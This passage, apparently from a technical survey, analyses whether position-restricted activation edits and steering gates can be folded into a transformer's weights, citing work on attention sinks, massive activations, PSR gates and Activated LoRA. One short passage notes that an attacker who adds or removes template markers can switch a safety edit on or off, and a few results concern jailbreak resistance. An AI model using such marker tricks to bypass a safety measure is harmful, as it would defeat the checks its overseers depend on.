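A matrix that sends a spanning set to zero is the zero matrix, so $A = 0$. Then $c = \delta(h_0) = 0$, so the patch has no effect anywhere.

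When states are single numbers, an affine patch that adds nothing at two different states adds nothing at any state, because the amount it adds is a straight-line function of the state. Suppose three positions have the states 1, 2 and 3, and the edit should add 1 only where the state is 2. A patch that adds nothing at 1 and 3 also adds nothing at 2. The least-squares fit to the desired changes 0, 1 and 0 is the constant 1/3, which adds a third of the edit at the right position and the same amount at the two wrong ones.

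In LLaMA-7B, where $d = 4{,}096$, a patch that leaves 4,097 affinely independent unedited states unchanged must be zero. A few long prompts contain that many tokens. If the states at unedited positions lie in a smaller affine subspace, a nonzero patch can still change states outside it. For example, suppose the states are $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, where the second coordinate is 1 at the edited position and 0 elsewhere. Adding the second coordinate to the first changes only the middle state. A marker token could supply such a coordinate.

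A nonlinear layer needs no extra coordinate. Three hidden units of an MLP can compute

$$\delta(h) = \max(0, h-1) - 2\max(0, h-2) + \max(0, h-3),$$

which equals 1 at $h = 2$ and 0 at $h = 1$, at $h = 3$ and everywhere beyond. The function bends at 1, 2 and 3, while an affine patch cannot bend at all. LoRA can exploit this too when it changes the matrix that feeds the hidden units, because the overall effect on the layer's output is then no longer affine. In a trained model, though, the existing units already have other uses, so the weights may not be able to add such a bump without disturbing something else.

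The nonlinear patch still applies at every position where the state is 2. If another position has the same state as the edited one for every choice of weights, no nonlinear function of that state can treat the two positions differently.

### Exact matches that remain possible

Suppose the model predicts only one token and the edit comes after the last attention block. No later computation passes information between positions, so the edited state affects only the prediction at position $n$. The weights can then apply the edit at every position, because the model never uses the altered predictions at earlier positions.

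As in any other layer, the MLP's output bias can absorb a fixed vector. If the edit is a general affine map $Mh + c$ just before the output matrix $U$, then

$$U(Mh + c) = (UM)h + Uc ,$$

so a new output matrix and bias reproduce it exactly. This second construction fails if a normalization step comes between the edit and $U$, because normalization is not linear. *WAQS* (2026) relies on the same property of affine maps to merge a steering method into a model's weights, which avoids recomputing the edit at each generation step.

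An example with the states 2, 4 and 6 shows that both conditions matter. The averaging layer turns them into the running averages 2, 3 and 4. Doubling only the last gives 2, 3 and 8, while doubling all of them gives 4, 6 and 8. The last value is 8 in both cases, so the first prediction is the same. But if the model then generates a token with state 8, the average at that token is 5. The edited model does not change this value, while the new weights double it to 10.

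If the edit instead comes before the averaging, doubling only the last state gives an average of 6, while doubling all three gives 8. When the model predicts only one token, the prompt always ends where the string ends, so there is still no contradiction. Some other weights might therefore match the edit, but there is no general method for finding them. The commonsense tests in *ReFT* come close to this case because the model gives its choice without any reasoning, but the edits act in lower layers, so the simple construction does not apply.

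For longer answers, the boundary problem disappears if no prompt in the set is the beginning of another, as when all prompts have the same length. If a string had two possible boundaries, it would begin with two different prompts, and the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The condition rules this out, so each string has at most one possible boundary and the edited model's predictions depend only on the string.

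A finite set of prompts that meets this condition, with answers of limited length, defines a finite table from strings to predictions, which a large enough network can store. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (2023) uses this approach in a proof. One attention layer gives each input sequence its own identifying values, and a feed-forward network maps these to the required outputs. The proof covers sequences without duplicate tokens, so it does not conflict with the repeated-token result.

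Storing a table doesn't determine what the model does on prompts outside it, and a particular pretrained model may be too small to hold it, especially if only a low-rank update is allowed. Having a finite set of prompts also doesn't by itself prevent the conflict in the table above. The prompts [2, 4] and [2, 4, 6] are enough to produce that conflict if the model can generate the 6.

A fixed template removes the ambiguity for any number of prompts if each one ends with a marker that appears nowhere else. The gpt-oss models use a similar chat format, in which special tokens mark message boundaries.

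The edit is harder to reproduce in a conversation with several turns, because the prompt for the second turn normally begins with the whole prompt for the first. The software edits the first closing marker during turn one, but leaves it unedited if it reprocesses the text during turn two. A causal model with fixed weights computes the same state at that marker in both turns, so it cannot match both the edited and the unedited state. It could still match the outputs in principle, because the last closing marker in the string shows where the current prompt ended.

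## When can weights recognise the first positions of a text?

The first positions of a text are easier for weights to recognise than the last prompt token. ReFT's prefix positions do not depend on where the prompt ends, except in short prompts. A causal model also computes $h_i$ from exactly $i$ tokens, so $h_i$ can in principle reflect $i$. Weights can reproduce a prefix edit only if the hidden state contains a positional signal (any feature that reveals its position) and the weights turn that signal into a gate.

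In a transformer that attends in both directions and has no position information, reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs, so no weights can single out the first position. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* shows that trainable position vectors remove this restriction. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that causal attention also removes it, even without position vectors. The first token attends only to itself, while the tenth attends to ten tokens, and this difference can affect their activations.

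### A gate that reads position vectors

Models such as GPT-2 add a position vector $\rho_i$ to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at position $i$, so the first layer receives $h_i = e_i + \rho_i$. Suppose some direction $u$ gives $u^\top h_i = 1$ at the first position and 0 at every other. One hidden unit of the MLP, with input weights $u$ and output weights $v$, then adds

$$\max(0,\, u^\top h_i)\, v ,$$

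which is $v$ at the first position and nothing elsewhere. For example, let "The sky is" have the states $(3, 1)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, where the second entry is the positional signal. With $u = (0, 1)$ and $v = (3, 0)$, the first entries become 6, 5 and 1. The unit runs at all three words but changes only "The".

To edit positions 1 to $p$, the gate needs a threshold between $p$ and $p+1$, and it should add the same amount at every position it edits. One ReLU unit can't do both, because its output keeps growing past the threshold. Two units can. With $z = u^\top h_i$ and $a < b$, the function

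$$\gamma(z) = \frac{\max(0,\, z-a) - \max(0,\, z-b)}{b-a}$$

is 0 for $z \le a$ and 1 for $z \ge b$. Both units have input weights $u$. Their biases are $-a$ and $-b$, and their output weights are $v/(b-a)$ and $-v/(b-a)$. The table takes $p = 2$, a signal $z = -i$, and the thresholds $a = -3$ and $b = -2$.

| Position | $z$ | $\max(0, z+3)$ | $\max(0, z+2)$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
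| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gap between the thresholds also allows for noise in $z$, which is useful because word embeddings usually have some component along $u$. If $z$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 at the positions to edit and between −0.2 and 0.2 elsewhere, then $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$ still give exactly 1 and 0.

Finding a good $u$ can be hard. With the original sine and cosine position vectors, it has to combine several components. The slowest component is roughly $\sin(i/10{,}000)$, which rises steadily for more than 15,000 positions, but neighboring positions near the start differ by only 0.0001, and small variations in the word embeddings would hide that difference. Fast components separate neighbors well but repeat. The pair $(\sin i, \cos i)$ is about $(0.84, 0.54)$ at position 1 and $(0.85, 0.53)$ at position 45, so a gate that reads only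 this pair would fire at both.

LoReFT needs more than a constant $v$, because its correction depends on the state. Let $f$ be one coordinate of the correction, with $|f| \le B$ on all inputs, and suppose an earlier layer has already written $\gamma$ to the residual stream as 0 or 1. Then

$$\gamma f = \max(0,\, f + 2B\gamma - B) - B\gamma .$$

With $f = 2$ and $B = 10$, this gives $12 - 10 = 2$ when the gate is on and 0 when it is off. A rank-$r$ correction needs $r$ such units and one more to carry $\gamma$. The match is still not exact in general, because the MLP reads the state before adding its own output, while ReFT's function reads the state afterwards.

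### What LoRA can change

LoRA cannot add hidden units, so it has to repurpose existing ones. To turn unit $k$ into the single-unit gate, it replaces the unit's input weights $w_k$ with $u$ and its output weights $c_k$ with $v$:

$$\Delta W_1 = \epsilon_k (u - w_k)^\top, \qquad \Delta W_2 = (v - c_k)\, \epsilon_k^\top ,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ has a 1 in entry $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Each change has rank one, and the two-unit gate needs rank two in each matrix. The thresholds also require biases, which LoRA usually leaves frozen, or an input coordinate that is always one.

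However, the model loses whatever unit $k$ did before, at every position. The loss is small if the unit was rarely active. Nothing is lost if some unit already responds only at the positions to edit, because LoRA can then leave $W_1$ alone and add a multiple of $v$ to that unit's output weights.

### Counting with an averaging head

Many leading models use rotary encoding, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, according to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025). Rotary encoding changes only the attention scores, so a token enters the first layer with the same state whatever its position, and any signal of absolute position has to come from attention.

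Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one layer is enough, even with no position encoding, if the input begins with a start token. In their construction, one attention head spreads its attention evenly, and its value is 1 at the start token and 0 at all other tokens. Counting the start token as position 1, the output at position $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t} .$$

The proof makes attention uniform by making all keys equal. Under rotary encoding, equal keys can still get different scores at different distances. But setting $W_Q = 0$ makes every rotated query zero, so all scores are equal and the construction still works.

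The signal falls as $t$ grows, so the gate for positions 1 to $p$ has the thresholds $1/(p+1)$ and $1/p$:

$$\gamma = p(p+1)\left[\max\!\Big(0,\, \tfrac{1}{t} - \tfrac{1}{p+1}\Big) - \max\!\Big(0,\, \tfrac{1}{t} - \tfrac{1}{p}\Big)\right] .$$

For $p = 3$, the bracket is 1/12 at positions 1, 2 and 3 and zero from position 4 on. If the edit should skip the start token, another unit can subtract $v$ there.

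The values at neighboring positions, $1/t$ and $1/(t+1)$, differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, which shrinks quickly as $t$ grows. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant bits. The last column shows the distance between adjacent bfloat16 numbers near $1/t$.

| Position $t$ | $1/t$ | Gap to the next position | Bfloat16 spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.018 | 0.00098 |
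| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000099 | 0.000061 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000076 |

After rounding, the first neighboring positions to share a value are 190 and 191, and near position 1,000 about eight positions share each value. If the coordinate already holds the number 1 before the head adds $1/t$, the rounding is coarser, and the first positions to share a value are 14 and 15. The longest prefix in ReFT's search on GSM8K was eleven tokens, so rounding alone would not prevent a match.

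A pretrained model may have no spare head, and setting $W_Q$ to zero in a head with 128-dimensional queries generally takes an update of rank 128. The model may also have no direction in which only the start token has a nonzero value. Suppose the start token has the value 1 and other tokens have independent random values of typical size $\epsilon$. Averaging over the first $t$ positions adds noise of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{t}$, while the start token's contribution to the average changes by about $1/t^2$ between neighboring positions. This change exceeds the noise only if $\epsilon$ is below about $t^{-3/2}$, which is 0.04 at position 8 and 0.001 at position 100.

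Rotary encoding offers another way to find early positions. If a head attends only to the token $k$ places back and that token is the start token, the current position is $k+1$. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) find that conventional rotary models at finite precision can simulate such lookback only within a bound that depends on the precision. A short prefix needs only a short lookback, but the bound still matters because the gate must also stay off at every later position.

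### Position in trained models

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) tested whether trained language models with no position encoding still learn position. It used probes, small networks trained to predict a token's position from its hidden state. In the first layer the probe did no better than a random baseline, but within four layers it could predict position. All the models lost much of this information in their final layers, so an edit there would have less of a positional signal to use.

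Part of the positional signal exists before training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), a probe could estimate position from a randomly initialized causal model with random input vectors, and its error fell as the model got deeper. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) summarizes the explanation that hidden states in such a model vary less at later positions. One would expect this from averaging over more tokens.

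Trained models may not compute position the way the $1/t$ construction does. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns across models trained with different position encodings, and found that the patterns of models without an encoding were most like those of a relative encoding and least like those of absolute and rotary encodings. A probe can also be a more complicated function than a low-rank update can add, so a successful probe does not guarantee a usable gate.

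### Why the first token stands out

For the first token alone, pretraining often builds the gate. The process starts with causal attention, because the first token attends only to itself. Its attention output depends only on its own value vector, while later outputs average several. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the effect with value vectors of length one that share a common direction, each at cosine $c$ to it, and are otherwise random. The expected squared length of the attention output at position $t$ is then

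$$c^2 + (1 - c^2) \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}^2 .$$

The sum is 1 at the first position and $1/t$ at position $t$ if attention is even, so a weaker version of the $1/t$ signal arises without a start token. In Llama-3.1-8B with its start token removed, the length of the first attention layer's output, averaged over many texts, was 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th. These drops are so small that length alone would not reliably separate neighbouring positions such as 7 and 8.

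The first token also differs in direction, and the model's MLPs use this difference. In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues found that first tokens and later tokens are linearly separable after the first attention layer, and that a single unit in the first MLP separates them perfectly. The second layer of Llama-2-7B contains a learned version of the position-one gate, hidden unit 7890. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this unit responds strongly to the first token and very little to later ones, and that it writes mainly to a few coordinates, such as number 2533.

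The result is massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in the hidden state. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B. The two largest averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median magnitude of about 0.2. They appeared after the second layer and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

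Attention sinks are closely related to these activations. After normalization, the huge coordinates dominate the first token's state, so its key is nearly the same on every input, and many heads learn queries that match that key. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also reports that in GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, attention scores for the first position are far beyond the range of scores for all other positions.

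Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested whether position or the token itself triggers the massive activations. They put every token in a model's vocabulary in the first position. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of tokens triggered massive activations there, but rarely did so at later positions. The way developers prepare training data may encourage this. As *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* explains, developers join documents and cut the result into equal chunks, so a chunk can begin with any token.

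Rather than counting tokens, the learned gate detects an attention output that has not been averaged, which normally occurs only at the first position. When Li and colleagues prevented a token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but just making the output vector longer did not.

Some other tokens imitate this condition. Periods and newlines can attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which leaves their outputs nearly unmixed. The 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues lists where massive activations occur:

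| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, delimiters and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

A gate that reads these activations would therefore be accurate in the first row but would also fire at other tokens in the second and third rows.

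### Using the first token's signal

Where the signal is clean, a rank-one LoRA update could use it without a hidden unit or a threshold. Normalization divides each state by its root mean square. In a LLaMA2-7B state whose 4,096 coordinates include 2,557 and −1,507, the root mean square is about 46, so the larger coordinate becomes about 55. An ordinary token's normalized coordinates have, by definition, a typical size of 1. A change to the value matrix that multiplies this coordinate by $\delta/55$ would therefore add $\delta$ to the first token's value vector and typically around 2% of $\delta$, with varying sign, to the others. Real models also rescale each coordinate after normalization, but equally at every position, so the ratio between the first token's coordinate and the others' stays the same.

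The massive activations could also act as a start token, which would help with longer prefixes. At position $t$, a head that averaged the large coordinate evenly over all positions so far would output about $55/t$, plus noise of about $1/\sqrt{t}$. By the earlier estimate, the difference between outputs at adjacent positions would exceed the noise up to about position 14. None of these papers fine-tuned a model to do this, so the estimate is only evidence that the signal is strong enough.

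The first token is easy to find but awkward to edit. Once the massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B, its state has a norm of about 3,000, so adding a vector of norm 10 changes the normalized state by only about 0.3%. A large edit is risky because the model depends on these activations. Setting them to zero lowered LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their usual values left it at 68.94%. A prefix edit may therefore have more effect if it is made before the massive activations appear, or if it acts on the tokens after the first.

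### When the signal fails

Removing the start token shows whether a model responds to the position or to the token. Peng and colleagues counted the attention heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention.

| Model | With start token | Without | Without, first two layers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.35% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 90.85% |
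| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 1.92% |

The Llama models mark the first position within two layers even without the start token, whereas Mistral depends almost entirely on that token to do so. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence to training with sliding-window attention, in which tokens far enough into the text can no longer attend to the first one. A gate built on Mistral's attention sink would stop working if software left out the start token. In rotary models, repeated tokens cause the opposite failure, where the gate opens at later positions because every copy can look like a first token.

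Padding can also shift the signal. Software that processes several prompts together often adds filler tokens in front of the shorter ones. If attention ignores the fillers, an averaging head still counts only real tokens. Absolute position vectors are more fragile because, without renumbering, four fillers give the first real token the fifth position vector, and the gate misses it.

Adding a system prompt pushes the text that used to come first to later positions. An edit defined on the first $p$ tokens then applies to the system prompt, as does a gate that depends on position, so the two still match. Both may be useless there, since they were trained on different text. If the software instead keeps editing the first $p$ tokens of the user's message, the gate acts on the wrong tokens.

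The gate based on the $1/t$ signal stays closed on long inputs because the signal keeps falling, but a gate learned from short prompts may open at positions beyond those in its training data. The model itself may also fail at such lengths. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on contexts of 1,024 tokens. On one group of documents, the rotary model's perplexity rose from 2.1 at 1,024 tokens to 2.7 at 1,200 and 252 at 1,400. The model without position encoding stayed near 2.1 at 1,400 tokens, but on longer documents its perplexity rose from 2.4 at 1,400 to 4.6 at 1,600.

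Newer architectures may remove the signal that marks the first token or make it exact. In 2026 experiments by Sun and colleagues, an extra normalization step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the share of sinks almost unchanged. Gates on the attention output that depend on the current hidden state nearly eliminated both the large activations and the sinks. Peng and colleagues' force-sink masking instead reserves a few coordinates for the first token and sets them to zero at every other position. In a model trained this way, a weight update that reads only those coordinates changes the first token and leaves all others exactly as they were.

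## Can marker tokens or a gate tell the weights where to act?

Fixed weights can locate the end of a prompt only if something in the text marks it. Chat software usually marks it with a template that wraps each message in fixed tokens. The tokens that open the model's answer come last in the prompt, where a boundary edit acts, so weights that respond to them can make the edit there.

### A unit that detects the marker

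Suppose a marker token ends every prompt and appears nowhere else, and the edit adds $v$ to its input embedding. The embedding table has a separate row for each token, so changing the marker's row from $e$ to $e + v$ reproduces the edit exactly, without a gate.

For an edit in a higher layer, the new row can instead be $e + u$, where $u$ is a flag direction that the other tokens don't use and the lower layers don't change. A hidden unit in the chosen layer then adds $v$ wherever the state has a component along $u$, as the position gates in the previous section did.

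Real templates usually need several tokens. A typical one opens each message with a start marker, the name of the role and an end marker. The end marker alone is ambiguous, because it also follows the word "user". A unit can check both tokens by computing

$$\max(0,\ m + r - 1),$$

where $m$ is 1 at an end marker and $r$ is 1 if the preceding token is "assistant", a fact that an attention head can copy forward. The result is 1 only when both conditions hold.

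A marker helps only from its own position onward. If ReFT edits the last seven positions of the prompt and the template supplies the last four tokens, the other three edited tokens are the end of the user's message. A causal model processes those three before the marker, so no weights can match the edited states there.

### The second turn of a chat

In an example chat, the marker's state is 2, and no other token has that state. The edit adds 5 at the last prompt token, and the next layer averages the states so far. The first prompt is a question with state 4, followed by the marker. The model answers with a token of state 6, the user asks a second question, also with state 6, and the template adds the marker again.

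| Procedure | Turn 1 states | Average at marker | Turn 2 states | Average at last marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4, 2 | 3 | 4, 2, 6, 6, 2 | 4 |
| Edit, text reprocessed | 4, 7 | 5.5 | 4, 2, 6, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Edit, cache kept | 4, 7 | 5.5 | 4, 7, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Marker unit | 4, 7 | 5.5 | 4, 7, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |

In the first turn, the marker unit matches the edit. In the second turn, it fires at both markers, but software that reprocesses the conversation edits only the last one. The unit therefore shifts the average by 2 instead of 1, and each further turn adds another active marker.

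Whether the marker unit fails depends on whether the software keeps the cache from the first turn. If it does, the old edit is still in the cache, and the unit matches again.

A template could also avoid the conflict by opening past answers with a different token from the one that opens the current answer. The old markers would then no longer trigger the unit, but the software would have to recompute the cache from the first replaced marker onward.

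### Missing and unwanted markers

A marker unit does nothing if the marker is absent, for example when a program sends plain text or uses another model's template. The original edit still works in those cases, because the software finds the last token by counting.

The opposite failure occurs when a user's message contains the marker, which makes the unit fire in the middle of the question. If the marker is ordinary text, such as a line reading "Response:", a user may paste it in by accident. A special token is safer if the software encodes a typed copy of its name as ordinary text. This failure matters most when the edit is a safety measure, because an attacker who can add or remove markers can switch the edit on or off.

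### A gate that depends on content

Gates can also respond to the content of the text instead of a fixed marker. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed such a gate by studying how an instruction changes a model's hidden states. They had a model write responses under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then ran the same responses through the model without the instruction. The difference between the hidden states in the two runs shows how strongly the instruction acted at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction acted strongly at sentence markers and at points where the response could turn sycophantic or not, and barely at many other tokens.

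A constant steering vector cannot imitate this pattern. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore scales the vector at each position:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \max(0,\ w^\top h_i + b)\, z .$$

Training finds $w$, $b$ and the vector $z$, while $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. With hidden states of length 4,096, each layer has 8,193 learned numbers.

The formula has the same form as one hidden unit of an MLP. If unit $k$ has input weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ and output weights $c_k$, then an MLP with input $x$ computes

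$$W_2 \max(0,\ W_1 x + b_1) = \sum_k \max(0,\ w_k^\top x + b_k)\, c_k .$$

A unit with input weights $w$, bias $b$ and output weights $\alpha z$ adds exactly the PSR term to this sum. The term has no position index, so the gate needs no information about position beyond what the hidden state contains.

In a real transformer, the match is exact only under certain conditions, the first of which concerns where the edit happens. Heyman and Vandeputte edit the residual stream. If the edit comes after a complete layer, its gate depends on a state that includes the MLP's output, while a new unit inside that MLP receives the state before that output is added. The two gates agree if the MLP's output has no component along $w$. Otherwise, an exact match generally requires a separate MLP block, one unit wide, between the layers. Its weights would still be fixed and shared, but standard software for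 the model doesn't support the extra block.

Normalization causes a second mismatch, because the MLP receives the state divided by its root mean square, while the PSR formula uses the unnormalized state. Suppose $b = -3$ and two states both have $w^\top h = 4$, with root mean squares 1 and 2. The PSR gate gives 1 for both. The MLP unit receives 4 and 2, so it gives 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. The two versions agree everywhere only if the root mean square is the same at every position, or if the new unit bypasses the normalization.

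Llama's MLP units pass one projection of the input through a smooth activation function and multiply the result by a second projection. A new unit of this kind can therefore approximate the sharp corner of PSR's gate but not reproduce it exactly.

A rank-one LoRA update looks similar. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that it adds a fixed direction with a weight that depends on the input. But that weight is linear, so it is zero only where the input has no component along one particular direction. PSR's gate is zero wherever $w^\top h + b \le 0$, so it can leave a large and varied set of tokens unchanged.

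### What the gate gained in experiments

Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR in two ways that resemble the two standards of reproduction. One minimizes the squared distance between the steered states and the states under the instruction. The other makes the instructed response more probable, without comparing states.

The table shows results for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), using the version trained on states. An LLM judge scored how strongly the responses expressed each trait, out of 100. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tuned $\alpha$ until the steered responses were as coherent as the prompted ones.

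| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When the edit was limited to a single layer, the gate improved the score by 9 to 25 points. With edits in all layers, it made little difference, and on the smallest model it scored lower than the constant vectors. Later layers may perform part of the gate's function. In the edited layer, single-layer methods left the model's states further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but in later layers they brought the states closer.

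The gate mattered far more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. On average over four models, a constant vector in one layer barely raised accuracy, from 10.2% without steering to 13.7%. PSR reached 61.6% in one layer and 67.7% in all layers, compared with 71.7% for an instruction in the prompt. These figures are for training on responses. Training on states gave only 34.5% in one layer, and for several types of instruction the states barely moved closer to their targets. One direction per layer was apparently not enough to match those states, although it could often produce the required output.

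Part of the remaining gap comes from the test, because five of its twelve instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single learned vector cannot vary. Without those types, PSR in all layers beat prompting on three of the four models.

On AxBench, which covers 500 concepts per model and scores from 0 to 2, PSR in all layers scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The best cited LoRA results were 0.793 and 0.631. Constant vectors in all layers, which have no gate, scored 0.783 and 1.053, so the gate accounts for only 0.088 and 0.067 of PSR's scores. On the smaller model, PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

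Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, kept PSR's formula but trained the gates directly on synthetic documents that illustrate a written set of ethical principles, rather than to imitate an instruction. They compared the gates with rank-4 LoRA updates. For each method, they also trained a second copy on neutral documents and subtracted its effect from that of the first. For the gates, this means adding one gated vector and subtracting another, which corresponds to two MLP units with opposite signs on their outputs.

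On Qwen3.5-4B, both the gates and LoRA, after the subtraction, raised the model's resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks by roughly 30 percentage points. Their protection lasted when the researchers inserted long stretches of book text before the attack, while a system prompt's protection faded until the model was less resistant than the unprotected one. This fits the earlier point about shrinking attention shares, which do not limit a gate or a weight update because both act directly at each token. The protected model also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests.

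None of these experiments tested whether PSR can reproduce an edit at chosen positions. Its gate opens wherever the hidden state meets a condition, so PSR can imitate such an edit only if the chosen positions are the ones that meet that condition.

### Activated LoRA

In a third approach, software chooses the position and switches between two sets of weights. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Activated LoRA* for systems in which one model handles most tasks and small adapters handle special ones, such as checking an answer. Switching to a new adapter is slow with ordinary LoRA because the adapter changes the keys and values of the whole conversation, so the software has to recompute the cache.

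Activated LoRA, or aLoRA, begins with an invocation sequence, a few tokens that the software appends to the conversation. Let $t$ be the position where the adapter starts. For the keys, the rule is

$$k_i = \begin{cases} W_K h_i & \text{if } i < t, \\ (W_K + \Delta_K)\, h_i & \text{if } i \ge t, \end{cases}$$

and the same rule applies to queries and values. Because attention is causal, all states before $t$ are identical in the two models, and the adapter can use the existing cache. In the implementation, $t$ is one token after the start of the invocation sequence.

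Suppose 10,000 tokens are already in the cache and the invocation adds 10. The new tokens require about 100,000 query-key comparisons per attention head, while reprocessing everything requires about 50 million. Actual speedups are smaller, because a model also does work that doesn't depend on the cache. Greenewald and colleagues tested seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, with an adapter writing 16 tokens to evaluate an answer. aLoRA was two to seven times as fast as LoRA with prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models with the longest prompts. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 58 times for a 16-token output and over 100 times for the first token alone.

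The gain in speed seems to cost little accuracy. Across seven benchmark tasks and four models, LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average, and the median difference was zero. But these averages conceal large differences in both directions. With Llama 3.1 8B, aLoRA scored 35% to LoRA's 86% at altering Hindi sentences, and 89% to LoRA's 52% at writing questions. Some of the test sets were also tiny, with fewer than 20 questions. Results on the tasks that aLoRA was designed for are more consistent:

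| Task | Measure | LoRA | aLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating certainty | Mean error (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a question is answerable | Weighted F1, SQuADRun | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| Rewriting search queries | Recall in top 5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Detecting jailbreaks | Accuracy | 94.3% | 92.5% |

aLoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than LoRA. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that this is because LoRA can rewrite the keys and values of the conversation so that they carry what the task needs, while aLoRA has to extract it from keys and values made for the base model. This is also why the adapter starts at the invocation sequence and not at the first generated token, which gives it a few extra positions to work with.

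### Why the switch is not in the weights

Li and colleagues' software shows where aLoRA's switch is located. For each position it computes the output with and without the adapter, then combines them using a mask $\mu_i$ that is 1 before the adapter starts and 0 afterwards:

$$\text{output}_i = \mu_i\, W h_i + (1-\mu_i)(W + \Delta)\, h_i .$$

The matrices $W$ and $\Delta$ are fixed, but the mask varies by position, and the software sets it after searching the prompt. No single matrix can replace $W$ and $\Delta$, so aLoRA is not a static weight change. If the mask were 0 at only one position, aLoRA would be a position-restricted edit to queries, keys and values.

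A network could in principle detect an invocation by itself, because every later token can attend to it. But it could not follow the software's rule, which is to look for the last occurrence of the sequence, according to the package's page on the Python Package Index. At the first occurrence, a causal model has no access to later tokens, so its computation there cannot depend on whether another occurrence follows. The software searches the whole prompt, so in a reprocessed two-turn chat it starts the adapter only at the second marker. An earlier copy in a user's message is also harmless, as long as the real sequence comes later. The same page recommends beginning and ending the sequence with special tokens, so that it is always tokenized the same way.

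Other steering methods use outside switches that would be even harder to reproduce with weights. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector at paragraph breaks in a model's reasoning, but in its smallest model it does so only after 256 generated tokens. Weights can detect a paragraph break, but the averaging head described earlier could not count precisely to 256 in bfloat16, even starting from the token that opens the reasoning. Some gates in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) depend on how uncertain the model was when it chose the current token. That information comes from the last layer at the previous position, which a middle layer cannot attend to. Another gate in that paper opens at random, which deterministic weights cannot imitate. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) uses a separate detector to decide whether a prompt concerns a fact to be changed, and leaves the model untouched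 if it does not.

The three main approaches compare as follows:

| | Marker unit | PSR gate | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the switch | Template tokens in the input | The hidden state at each token | Software that searches the prompt |
| Cost | A new embedding row or a few hidden units | One vector and one gate per edited layer | Masking code, and sometimes a higher rank |
| Extra code at run time | None | None if the gate fits into an MLP | Always |
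| Main failures | Missing or copied markers, old markers in reprocessed chats | Unwanted tokens with similar states, behavior that needs several directions | Missing invocation, tasks that depend on changing earlier keys and values |

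## Can the effect of added context tokens be moved into the weights?

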